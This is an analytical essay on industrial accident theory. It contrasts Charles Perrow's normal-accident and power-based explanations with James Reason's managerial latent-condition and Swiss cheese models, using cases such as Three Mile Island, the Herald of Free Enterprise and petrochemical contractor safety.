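# Power, profit and elite interests in accident theory: Perrow's critique of managerial explanations of safety

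## Two explanations of industrial accidents and the question of power

Accident theory is the study of why hazardous technologies such as nuclear plants, chemical works, ferries and aircraft fail, and how people could prevent these failures. Two of its best-known explanations come from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist at Yale, and James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Reason traced accidents to decisions that managers and designers make long before anything goes wrong, and he thought organizations could find and repair the resulting weaknesses before they led to an accident.

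Both men argued against the habit of blaming the worker who made the last mistake and looking no further. They disagreed about the underlying causes. Perrow did not see power as a major cause when he first studied the accident on which he built his theory, but he later came to believe that a good part of the explanation is who controls a dangerous system and who profits from running it.

### Three Mile Island

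The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, partly melted on 28 March 1979. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the physical sequence. At about four in the morning, the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. The control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

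The staff also could not see how much water covered the core, because the reactor vessel had no gauge for that. In normal operation the vessel was always full. They relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls pressure in the circuit, and that level was high. Filling the tank completely could damage the plant, so they cut back the flow of emergency cooling water. They also switched off the coolant pumps when low pressure made them vibrate. The core ran short of water and overheated.

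Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's 1984 volume lists the four failures he counted. First the pumps stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and produced a false signal. Emergency pumps then started, but they were pumping against valves that somebody had closed during maintenance two days before. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown that the valves were closed, and nobody noticed for eight minutes. The other two failures were the stuck relief valve and its false indicator. All four failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds, and the relief valve then stayed open for 140 minutes.

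The valve had failed once before at the same unit, and the indicator light was added in response. It showed only whether the controls had *sent* the valve a signal to open or close, which is cheaper to provide than a reading of the valve's actual position. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), called this "a parsimonious step". He was much kinder to the operators. Their instruments contradicted one another, some were faulty, and so many alarms were sounding that the staff had to turn some off. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer. The operators had to choose how much water to pump in before anyone could know which kind of accident they were in.

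According to the NRC, the two million or so people nearby received an average dose of about one millirem above background, compared with six for a chest X-ray, and investigators found no detectable effects on health. But Perrow was alarmed by how close the plant had come to a far worse accident, and by how trivial the steps leading there had been.

### Why Perrow thought some accidents inevitable

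Perrow identified two properties in the case. *Interactive complexity* is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. *Tight coupling* is a lack of slack, time or substitutes, so that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A *normal accident*, which he also called a system accident, is one caused by unexpected interactions of several failures in a complex, tightly coupled system, despite serious efforts at safety. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

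Complexity and tight coupling vary independently. Perrow (2001) illustrates this in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory. An assembly line is linear, so a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one at the end. A dam is also linear but tightly coupled, so nobody can isolate the damage when a component fails. A university has many unplanned interactions but survives them, because another teacher can take a class and the dean can reverse a bad decision the next month. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, as are chemical plants, aircraft and space missions on Perrow's chart.

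Perrow argued that good management could not cope with this, partly because safety devices are themselves parts that can fail and interact, so each new safeguard makes the system a little harder to understand. He also saw a dilemma about authority. Tight coupling requires central control, because things move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralized control, because only the people next to the machinery can make sense of a small, odd failure. An organization cannot easily do both, and Perrow found no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency.

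Perrow therefore recommended that society abandon, sharply scale back, or redesign any system that could kill hundreds of people in one accident or contaminate large areas of land. A redesigned system would be simpler and more loosely coupled. In 1981 he also wanted owners to pay for accidents, and he objected to the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that limits a nuclear utility's liability and leaves taxpayers to pay the rest. A plant manager can do almost none of this. Perrow was addressing legislators and the public, who can decide whether a technology should exist.

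Engineers have disputed that such accidents are inevitable. An article from the American Nuclear Society traces Three Mile Island to two fairly minor omissions in design and safety analysis. Nobody had fully appreciated that the relief valve mattered for safety, or told its manufacturer so, and the plant's safety analysis did not cover leaks from very small breaks. The article argues that correcting either omission would have prevented the accident. That may well be true, but it does not quite answer Perrow's claim that systems of this kind contain many such omissions and that finding them all is impossible.

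The engineer Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) make a more damaging criticism in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They point out that the industries in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart do not have the accident records his argument would suggest. Commercial flying is remarkably safe, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and mining, which Perrow placed low on the chart, has killed people steadily. They quote a footnote in which Perrow conceded that he might have judged how complex an industry was partly from how often it had system accidents, which would make the argument circular. They also object that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, and that engineers usually have some control over both. They still call his identification of the two properties a substantial contribution. Complexity and coupling therefore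 remain real sources of danger, but Perrow's judgments about whole industries look much less reliable. If designers can choose how complex and tightly coupled a plant will be, it is also natural to ask what goals guide their choices.

### Reason and the latent condition

Reason started from the idea that operators mostly inherit the problems that lead to accidents. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites an industry body's review of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The review identified 387 root causes, and by Reason's reckoning operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of them. Most of the others stemmed from maintenance work or managers' decisions.

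His central idea is the *latent condition*, a weakness created by earlier decisions on design, budgets or procedures, which lies dormant until it combines with an error at the point of work. He compared these weaknesses to pathogens that live in the body for years before causing illness. They pass down through the organisation. Senior executives set the goals for production and safety and allocate money, people and time, and line managers turn those decisions into rosters, training and maintenance. Where these fall short, the workforce is tired, hurried or poorly trained, and makes mistakes.

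One of Reason's cases was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crew left the doors open through an oversight, but they were overworked and short-handed, and management was pressing hard to keep to the schedule for docking at Dover. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had also left the ship trimmed nose-down. Reason argued that such accidents need several causes at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone.

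Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, presented the idea in its famous form, the Swiss cheese model. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and written procedures. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, but these holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from errors made on the spot, and others from latent conditions. Reason compared the errors to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and the latent conditions to the swamps where they breed, and he advised draining the swamps.

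In his 1990 paper, Reason wrote of latent *failures* and assumed that they began in "the errors of high-level decision makers". In his 2000 paper, he wrote of latent *conditions* and said that the decisions behind them might be mistaken but need not be. The later version is probably more accurate, since a sensible decision can also create a weakness, but it moves the discussion slightly further from the question of who is responsible.

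The advice to safety specialists and the managers they serve is to look for general weaknesses rather than individual slips, encourage staff to report near misses without fear of blame for honest mistakes, and get the results to executives who will act on them. Reason asked for a "comprehensive management programme" that covers the person, the team, the task, the workplace and the institution. His models were organizations that seem to run dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

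This is a *managerial account*, an explanation that locates the causes and cures of accidents in how an organization is managed and takes its goals and ownership as given. Reason did not side with managers. He looked well above the operator, and in 1990 he put regulators and designers among the sources of latent failure, held that people higher in an organization have more opportunity to create such failures, and described "pathological" organizations that habitually sacrifice safety to productivity. In 2000 he remarked that separating a worker's unsafe act from any institutional responsibility is "clearly in the interests of managers". But his causal chain starts with executives setting goals, and it leaves out who appointed them and who gets the money when production is put before safety. Later users of the scheme also look no higher than the organization. The highest of the four levels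 that Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe is "Organizational Influences".

### One memo, read three ways

Perrow's and Reason's theories overlap more than people usually assume. Reason cited Perrow and agreed that complex, tightly coupled systems would have more latent failures. The theories differ on whether anyone can find these weaknesses before an accident, and an episode in the lead-up to Three Mile Island is a fair test of that question.

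In September 1977 the same type of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity and they found the fault before it damaged the core. According to Perrow, an engineer from Babcock & Wilcox investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with this equipment against cutting the water back too soon. His superior took up the matter, but the memo then stalled for months in the customer service division. When a colleague finally asked about it at the water cooler, he came away unsure what the answer meant. The company sent out the warning after the accident at Three Mile Island.

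Reason would call this a textbook latent condition, known and curable. After a six-month investigation, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reached a similar diagnosis, calling for changes in organization, procedures and practices and "above all" in attitudes. Perrow disagreed, arguing that the memo had been handled normally and only looked misfiled once the accident had happened. The NRC was receiving about 2,000 reports of significant events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them, so it was unclear which ones anyone should have read.

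This is a strong general point about hindsight, but it is weak when applied to this memo. The engineers had described the dangerous action precisely, could point to a real incident, and kept asking for an answer. Because they had foreseen the interaction in writing, it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

Perrow's own article contains material for a third explanation, which he did not pursue. It concerns what the firms wanted, rather than surprises inside the machinery or poor communication alone. The memo went to customer service because that division dealt with anything that might unduly interrupt service, and a completely filled pressurizer means a long shutdown during which the utility must buy electricity instead of selling it. Perrow wrote that in ordinary times the industry's organizations have an interest in playing down dangers and avoiding costly shutdowns.

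### The missing power theorist

Readers of Perrow's earlier work might have expected him to explain accidents in terms of power. The first edition of his textbook *Complex Organizations*, in 1972, argued that power played a larger part in organizations than his mentor, Philip Selznick, would admit, and by the 1986 edition power had become the book's explicit theme. Yet between those editions he wrote a theory of accidents in which power plays only a small causal role. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, a short memoir of his ideas, Perrow (2012) recalls being asked in 1979 for a position paper on Three Mile Island: "Something other than power was at work here, I quickly decided". He thought the accident was a matter of structure, complexity and coupling, which nobody had explored.

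The 1981 article already gives power some role. It explains why owners prefer to call an accident a freak event or, failing that, to blame a single faulty part. The first label frees them from liability, and the second lets them keep the system running. But in this account, interests mainly shape what people say about accidents and which technologies get built, while the accidents themselves result from the system's structure.

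In 2001 Perrow admitted that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents", but he said the more alarming possibility was that an accident would have come eventually even if they had. Setting aside their apparent lack of effort was a legitimate way to isolate a new idea, but it left something he knew out of his account of the 1979 accident. The admission is also hard to reconcile with his insistence in 2012 that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe.

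Perrow predicted in 1984 that a major nuclear accident would happen within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he judged that neither was a normal accident. In 2012 he pointed out that TEPCO, the utility at Fukushima, had finally admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquake and tsunami dangers. He had already returned to the subject of power in an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* and in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), where he argued that concentrations of hazardous material, population and political power make disasters worse. He also developed a separate concept, executive failure, for harm that leaders knowingly risk.

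In 2012, Perrow described Fukushima, Bhopal and other accidents as "management failures", a phrase Reason could also have used. If the two differ here, they must differ over what causes these failures. That difference would matter in practice, because better reporting helps when executives do not know about a danger, but does much less when they know and have reasons to carry on. The question is therefore whether management-centred accounts of accidents leave out who sets the goals, who gains from them and who bears the harm.

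## How power entered Perrow's theory in 1999

In 1984 Perrow wrote at length about who profits from dangerous technology and whom it hurts, mostly in a late chapter on risk assessment, the field that estimates a technology's possible harm and weighs it against the benefits. Most of this discussion has little bearing on his explanation of how accidents happen. He made power part of that explanation in the afterword to the 1999 edition. A reader posted long extracts from this edition, with page numbers, as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). The extracts are a typed copy with some errors, so their exact wording is less certain than their substance, much of which Perrow repeated in *Accidents, Normal*.

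### What the 1984 text already contained

The risk assessors Perrow criticized separated voluntary risks, such as skiing, from involuntary ones, such as chemical waste leaching into the ground. He thought they missed a more important difference. A firm that runs a dangerous plant imposes a risk for profit and could reduce it, whereas a skier accepts a risk for pleasure and a driver has some control over it. Control mattered more to him than consent. People who drive to work have little choice about going but can steer, while people who fly on holiday choose to go but depend entirely on the airline and the air traffic controllers. Perrow thought markets gave people some crude protection against risks they control themselves, and that government had to deal with the others.

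He also objected to how assessors added up costs. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had pointed out that cost-benefit analysis ignores who gets the money. A project that only redistributed wealth would look like pure cost, because the transfer costs something and total wealth stays the same. Perrow made a similar point about danger, which falls more heavily on some social classes than on others. His scheme sorted victims into four groups: operators; other staff and users, such as passengers; bystanders; and fetuses and future generations. People further down the list are generally more numerous, and they get less compensation and know less about the danger.

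Perrow concluded that risk assessment "all too frequently (but not always)" supports the activities that elites favour. He made exceptions, such as Decision Research, an Oregon company whose work he praised. In 1985, a reviewer of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* welcomed his concern for future generations but found his economics "vague and superficial". The reviewer's example was Perrow's judgement that abandoning nuclear power would cause serious economic disruption, but that this might be better than contaminating a populated area.

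All of this concerns which risks a society accepts and doesn't explain why a particular ship sinks. One case in the 1984 text does connect money to how an accident happened. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* was heading for Milford Haven in Wales, and British Petroleum's agent had told the captain that if he missed high water he would have to wait five days. He also needed about four hours in calm water beforehand to move oil between tanks, because the ship sat too deep to enter the harbour. He therefore went at full speed through the Isles of Scilly, a short cut that would save about six hours. Fishing boats delayed his final turn. When he ordered the wheel hard to the left, nothing happened, because he had left the steering on automatic. The ship struck the rocks and spilled about 100,000 tons of oil.

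Perrow admitted that nobody really knew why the captain did everything he did, but he thought production pressure had clearly contributed. This is pressure to deliver output, speed or savings at the expense of safety margins. It had brought the ship closer to hazards and used up its slack, which moved the voyage towards the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart. Commercial pressure therefore fits within the theory, because it can change how tightly coupled a system is, but Perrow did not make it a general part of the theory until later.

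Where owners plainly knew about a danger, Perrow put the case outside his theory. By his account, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche knew that its plant at Seveso could cause dioxin contamination, and had placed the process in northern Italy because the company would not allow it in Switzerland. He classed the 1976 explosion at the plant as a component failure, which comes from a bad design, a broken part or an operator's mistake and involves no mysterious interaction.

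CAIDA's *normal accidents*, a web page from an internet research group, reproduces the closing lines of the book. In them, Perrow attributed the problems to "systems that elites have constructed", which people could therefore change or abandon, rather than to individual motives, individual errors or political ideologies. He presented elites as the builders of dangerous systems, but had yet to argue in general terms that they also make existing systems more dangerous by the way they run them.

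### Disasters the original theory did not explain

By 1999 Perrow had several famous disasters to account for. Gas leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide plant at Bhopal in India in 1984, the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. *Normal Accidents* (2000), a short review of the new edition in MIT Technology Review, said these disasters bore out Perrow's warnings about complexity and coupling "perfectly". Perrow disagreed, writing in *Accidents, Normal* that none of the four was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes, and all four disasters were avoidable.

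Perrow therefore needed to explain why people fail to prevent avoidable accidents, even at plants where one could kill thousands. His three reasons were production pressure, investigations by bodies with a stake in the findings, and the "socialization of risk", in which a firm keeps the gains from a dangerous practice and the public pays for the losses.

Perrow also pointed out that catastrophes are rare. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over twenty years that had the same catastrophic potential, but none coincided with the other conditions needed for a catastrophe, such as the wrong wind and a crowded, unwarned population nearby. An executive can therefore run a dangerous plant for a whole career without seeing a catastrophe. Perrow suggested that an important reason elites keep building such systems may be that it is hard to kill hundreds of people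 at once.

These reasons rest on the *power theory of organizations*, the view that organizations are tools that the people in control use for their own ends. Perrow had mentioned the theory only briefly in 1984, and he credited the political scientist Scott Sagan with showing that he could have made much more use of it.

### Efficiency goals

In the afterword, Perrow complained that safety research takes an organization's goals for granted. He said researchers looked for ways to make the drive for efficiency compatible with safety, but rarely asked how important efficiency should be in a risky system, or "who has the power to impose those goals". The complaint leads into his quarrel with the sociologist Diane Vaughan over the *Challenger* launch. He also gave an example from his own work. He had interviewed air traffic controllers on the assumption that their job was safety, and their answers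 had fitted his questions. The writer William Langewiesche made no such assumption and found that controllers judged themselves by how well they used valuable landing slots, and treated safe landings as a constraint on that task.

This example only partly supports Perrow's argument. He wrote elsewhere that commercial flying is about as safe as anything risky can be. Controllers can evidently push hard for throughput without causing crashes, as long as someone enforces the constraint, so an efficiency goal alone predicts accidents poorly.

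Owners' goals also affect design, which is relevant to the engineers' objection that people choose how complex and tightly coupled a plant will be. American power companies took their reactor design from the nuclear navy. The navy's reactors were smaller and did not have to produce huge, continuous output. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow wrote that the industry scaled the design up "to an unsafe level to achieve economies of scale". He contrasted the American reactors with Canadian ones that were reportedly safer and more forgiving but far less efficient. If he was right, some of the danger he had once attributed to nuclear technology came from a decision to lower costs.

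Perrow still held that a pure system accident needs no production pressure. But pressure causes more small failures, which matters a great deal when an accident requires several at once. If hurried work doubles the chance of each of four independent failures, the chance of all four happening together rises sixteenfold. Failures in one plant are seldom independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how modest haste could greatly increase the risk of a rare accident.

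### Contractors and the missing injuries

The afterword to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* claims that chemical companies were giving their most dangerous work to small, non-union firms whose employees had less experience, less skill and lower pay. Much of this work took place during maintenance and "turnarounds", when a plant shuts down for an overhaul. The companies then reported very low accident rates because their statistics covered only their own employees. Perrow concluded that "both risks and statistics are thus exported."

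Government evidence supports him on the statistics. After an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in October 1989, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, paid the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to study the industry's workforce. In *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*, Frazier (1991) told Congress on behalf of its auditors, the General Accounting Office, that each employer reported only its own employees' injuries. An injury to a contractor's employee inside a petrochemical plant would therefore count towards another industry, such as construction. OSHA used these figures to choose which industries to inspect. The petrochemical industry's rate was below the average for all industries, so it did not qualify as high-hazard, though Frazier thought the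 rate would probably be higher if it included everyone on site. OSHA's head, Gerard Scannell, admitted at a congressional hearing that the figures were inaccurate (*Petrochem Health, Safety Training at Issue*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991).

Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991) reports the institute's main findings. The institute surveyed plant managers, contracting firms, 600 direct employees and 600 contract workers, and studied nine plants closely. Contract workers did 32 per cent of the hours in ordinary periods and 54 per cent during turnarounds. They received less safety training than direct employees, and 45 per cent had five years' experience or less in the industry, compared with 16 per cent of direct employees. Ten per cent of contract workers reported an injury in 1989 that led to lost time or light duty, compared with 7 per cent of direct employees.

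In the nine plants, contract workers made up an average of 37 per cent of the hourly workforce. If the survey's injury rates held there, about 8 per cent of all workers suffered such an injury. Counting only direct employees would give 7 per cent but leave out nearly half of the people who were hurt. This estimate is rough because it combines a survey with separate case studies, but it suggests that the reporting rule hid many injuries even where it changed the rate only modestly.

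There is much less evidence that contracting *causes* disasters. The Chemical Manufacturers Association objected that the institute had shown no link between contractors and major process accidents. The objection was reasonable. Contract workers were younger and did more hazardous jobs, so their higher injury rate does not isolate the effect of contracting, and individual injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The president of Exxon Chemical said his company's data showed no connection either, but the institute had found existing data inadequate for tracing the root causes of incidents at individual plants. The president of the oil and chemical workers' union accused the industry of obstructing the study, and both sides had a financial interest in the answer.

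Chemical companies benefited from this reporting system because a low published rate made routine inspections less likely. That does not mean anyone designed it to protect them, since employers in every industry reported only on their own staff.

Perrow gave a similar example of socialized risk. Insurers had traditionally promoted safe practices because they had to pay for fires and explosions. *Accidents, Normal* describes a large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies. It hired more traders, employed fewer property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up riskier properties to bring in more premiums to trade. Losses rose, but the trading profits more than covered them. The public had to live with the additional fires. Perrow gave no figures for these fires, and one company's behaviour is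 weak evidence about the whole insurance industry. But the example shows how a private check on danger can weaken without anyone deciding to make plants less safe.

### Who decides what happened

People learn little from an accident if the official account of it is wrong, and Perrow argued that organizations compete to write that account. His main example came from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who did long fieldwork on an 18-storey government building in Binghamton, New York, after dioxins contaminated it. Perrow seems to have studied the same case, since *Charles Perrow CV* lists a 1981–82 project called "Dioxin in the Office Building".

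The accident was a simple component failure, but its messy aftermath involved janitors, local and state agencies, the medical society, a decontamination company, independent scientists, a citizens' group and the governor. Organizations fought over what had caused the accident, how great the danger was, who was responsible and who would control the clean-up. The county health commissioner was eventually fired.

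Clarke analysed this with the "garbage can" model of organizations, in which problems, solutions and people meet largely at random because goals are unclear and participants come and go. By Perrow's account, Clarke also showed that this confusion is a problem for powerful organizations, because it gives a local health department or a group of citizens some chance to influence what counts as an acceptable risk. Perrow warned, however, that the model can hide intent and struggles over interests. Even when all the participants are confused, some have far more money and authority than others.

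Clarke's study concerns what happened after an accident, so it cannot show that power caused one. He later examined advance plans for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown, protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war and dealing with massive oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents" because they rested on unrealistic assumptions and extrapolated from minor incidents. According to Perrow, such plans helped organizations persuade regulators and the public to accept activities that nobody could control if they went wrong.

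Leo Tasca, a graduate student of Perrow's, found evidence of bias in a source Perrow had relied on for *Normal Accidents*, the marine accident reports of the Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. For his 1990 dissertation, Tasca took four cases in which a ship had hit a stationary object and caused very large damages, and compared the official findings with the records of the lawsuits that followed. According to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999*, the official finding of probable cause in all four cases ignored the factors that would have made the shipowner liable. The claimants won all four lawsuits, and the owners had to pay damages they would otherwise have avoided. Perrow had used one of these cases in 1984, though with some scepticism, and in 1999 he called the evidence of bias "conclusive".

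Four cases are too few to support that claim. They do show that official investigators sometimes left out facts that mattered to owners, and that those facts could be found. Every omission favoured the owner, which is suggestive. If errors were equally likely to favour either side, all four would favour the owner only one time in sixteen. But mistaken official findings are most likely to come to light in successful lawsuits over heavy damages, so we cannot infer from these cases how often investigators got it wrong. Courts also decide who must pay, which gives the claimants' lawyers every reason to look for the owner's faults. Some of the difference may therefore come from better evidence at trial rather than from official deference to shipowners.

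Perrow attributed the bias to shipping having few strong organizations to challenge the owners. Unions were weak or absent, shippers were fragmented and the Coast Guard had lost strength. He expected the NTSB's aviation investigators to be less biased. Someone could test this by repeating Tasca's comparison for air crashes.

Aviation offers some evidence that independence matters. In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a scheme for reporting near accidents, but pilots and controllers did not support it. After a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, it emerged that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal scheme. The FAA then started a new scheme, run by NASA, which gave people who reported immunity except in extreme cases. It received over 4,000 reports a year. Because immunity and independence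 were introduced together, it is hard to say which made the difference.

### Profit and organizations

Despite his attention to owners and profits, Perrow says in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* that the underlying cause "is not simply 'capitalism'" but organizational. He cites the sociologist William Freudenburg, who found that the degree to which people held large organizations accountable for their actions predicted public concern about risk better than political values or technical expertise did. However, this is evidence about public opinion, and the public could be wrong about what causes accidents.

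Organizations without shareholders support Perrow's argument better. The 1984 text describes a US Army weapons plant near Denver that got rid of contaminated water by forcing it down a well two miles deep. Six weeks later, earthquakes began in Denver, which had not had one for eighty-one years. People suspected the cause within a year, but the army denied it and kept pumping. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and American air traffic controllers work for the government.

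Perrow's position is consistent if profit is only one of the ends for which people use organizations. The head of a public agency may care about a launch date, a budget or a reputation, and any of these can compete with safety. Private ownership then matters because it can strengthen production pressure. Perrow thought privatization and deregulation were increasing this pressure and helping dangerous systems avoid scrutiny, but in the afterword he does not measure how much market conditions add to the more general problem of other goals competing with safety.

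The broader version is also harder to test, because nearly every organization has powerful members with goals besides safety, including organizations that never have a disaster. In *Accidents, Normal* Perrow criticized investigators who blame an accident on two conditions they find afterward, without looking at plants that had the same conditions and no accident. The same criticism applies to blaming accidents on production pressure. Testing his argument would require comparing similar plants whose owners or managers face different pressures, but apart from a study of refineries, the afterword relies mostly on individual cases.

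## Production against protection in Reason's model

Reason agreed with Perrow that commercial goals push organizations towards danger, and he described in more detail how this happens. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason (1997) plotted protection, meaning the money, time and people that an organization puts into its defences, against production. Greater output usually brings greater hazards, so protection ought to rise with production. A company is heading for catastrophe if it spends far too little on protection, and for bankruptcy if it spends far too much.

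The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, uses a version of this chart in its training. Its course slides label the two limits "bankruptcy" and "catastrophe" and the area between them the "safety space". ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* advises organizations to define a boundary that gives early warning when the balance between production and protection is going wrong, much as financial controls warn of approaching bankruptcy.

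### Drift in quiet times

Organizations rarely stay in one place on the chart. Work Safety Hub, a safety firm that summarizes Reason's diagram on its blog, says production usually grows faster than protection until there is an accident. Managers then spend heavily on safety for a while, but over several quiet years the money gradually goes back to production.

Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, called these quiet years "the unrocked boat", a phrase he borrowed from a writer describing the period before the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He thought it also fitted Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. Shortly before the collapse, managers in London noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in their Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later said that they had no excuse for failing to put balancing the books first, "but there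 was always something else more pressing".

Reason returned to the safety space in *In Search of Safety*, the last chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*. There he placed organizations along a line from vulnerable, like an egg balanced on an upturned bowl, to resistant, like an egg inside a bowl. Forces at each end push organizations back towards the middle. Near the vulnerable end, losses and near misses alarm managers, and regulators and the public demand improvements. Near the resistant end, managers "forget to be afraid" and move resources back to production.

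### Why production usually wins

In his 1990 paper, Reason held that production and safety are compatible in the long run but compete for resources in the short run. He gave two reasons why production tends to get priority. First, spending on output has fairly certain results, whereas spending on safety does not, because chance plays a large part in accidents. Second, a manager who adds a shift soon sees the extra output, while one who pays for better maintenance sees, at best, nothing happen. Most feedback about safety is bad news that arrives irregularly, and it may only become compelling after a disaster.

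A manager can infer little about a plant's safety from several years without a major accident. Suppose the plant's yearly chance of a major accident is either 1 per cent or 0.2 per cent, and the manager considers the two equally likely. After five years without a major accident, the manager should be only 51 per cent confident that the plant has the lower risk. After twenty such years, this would rise to 54 per cent.

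Reason therefore wanted managers to collect other evidence, such as near misses and regular checks on maintenance, training and scheduling. In 1990 he observed that most organizations counted accidents and injuries, but few had channels for informing senior people about latent conditions. He also knew that executives could misread good information. They might attribute a bad record to careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing the safety equipment they had already bought.

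Better reporting seems to help in some places. *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter in Reason's 1997 book, describes a British Airways scheme that encouraged flight crews to report incidents without fear of discipline, except in rare cases. The reporting rate more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. The number of reports the airline classed as severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. The airline graded these reports itself, so the fall is weaker evidence than a fall in crashes would be. An airline also has unusually good reasons to act on such reports, because its own customers and crews are aboard when something goes wrong.

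Reason's 1990 paper cites a comparison by the safety researcher Urban Kjellén of companies matched on other variables. The best guide to whether a company was safe or unsafe was how much its top management cared about safety, followed by the quality of its safety information. If that finding holds generally, executives' priorities matter at least as much to safety as their knowledge.

### Rasmussen and the safety boundary

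Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at Risø National Laboratory, studied the same pressure from the bottom of the organization up. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured everyday work as movement within a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe.

People have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so overall the work drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. An accident may follow if people cross that boundary and cannot get back.

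An accident can happen without anyone making an obviously reckless decision. Rasmussen mapped the decisions behind the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge. Extra equipment added weight to the ship, truck companies routinely exceeded their declared loads, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. Operations managers had moved the ship to Zeebrugge and were pressing the crew to save time. These people worked in different departments and firms, each trying to be efficient, and none of them could see how their decisions would combine.

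Having several layers of defence can make the problem worse. If a plant has four safeguards, a worker can bypass one with no visible effect, so doing it again seems safe. Whether it is safe depends on what other people have done to the other three. Rasmussen expected all the defences to decay under constant pressure to save money. He argued that court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, a British chemical plant, showed a systematic movement towards danger rather than a coincidence of independent failures.

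The simple version of the Swiss cheese model needs an important correction, because the same cost pressure can open holes in every slice at once. However, Rasmussen attributed the movement to an "aggressive, competitive environment", which is an odd description of Chernobyl, a Soviet power station whose staff may have been under pressure to deliver but had no competitors.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Safety campaigns help only while someone keeps resisting the pressure to economize. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn how to work near it, which might also make them more productive.

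Rasmussen looked further above the company than Reason usually did. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, he argued, competition neutralized the insurers and national authorities that should have checked the shipowners. Owners also influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and certify them. He mentioned a marine safety official who feared that ships would become less safe because banks and investors, rather than shipping professionals, increasingly ran them. Rasmussen saw that ownership could matter, but in his diagrams financial pressure comes from outside and affects everyone who makes decisions, and he did not ask whether some of those people had chosen to apply it.

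### Who chooses the balance

Perrow complained in 1999 that safety research takes an organization's goals for granted. Reason did this by treating the balance between production and protection as one manager's problem, without asking who chose that balance or who gained from it. In its course slides, ICAO makes the assumption explicit by calling the choice "the management dilemma". The diagram shows one decision-maker with one pool of resources and two ways to fail.

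Bankruptcy is a misleading limit for most of these decisions. Reason's *In Search of Safety* describes two imperatives for every commercial organization, to keep its risks as low as possible and to stay in business. But a profitable company could spend much more on protection without coming close to bankruptcy, by giving up some dividends, bonuses or expansion. So even well inside the safety space, somebody must decide how much of the surplus goes to owners and executives and how much to reducing the danger to workers and neighbours, who rarely take part in the decision.

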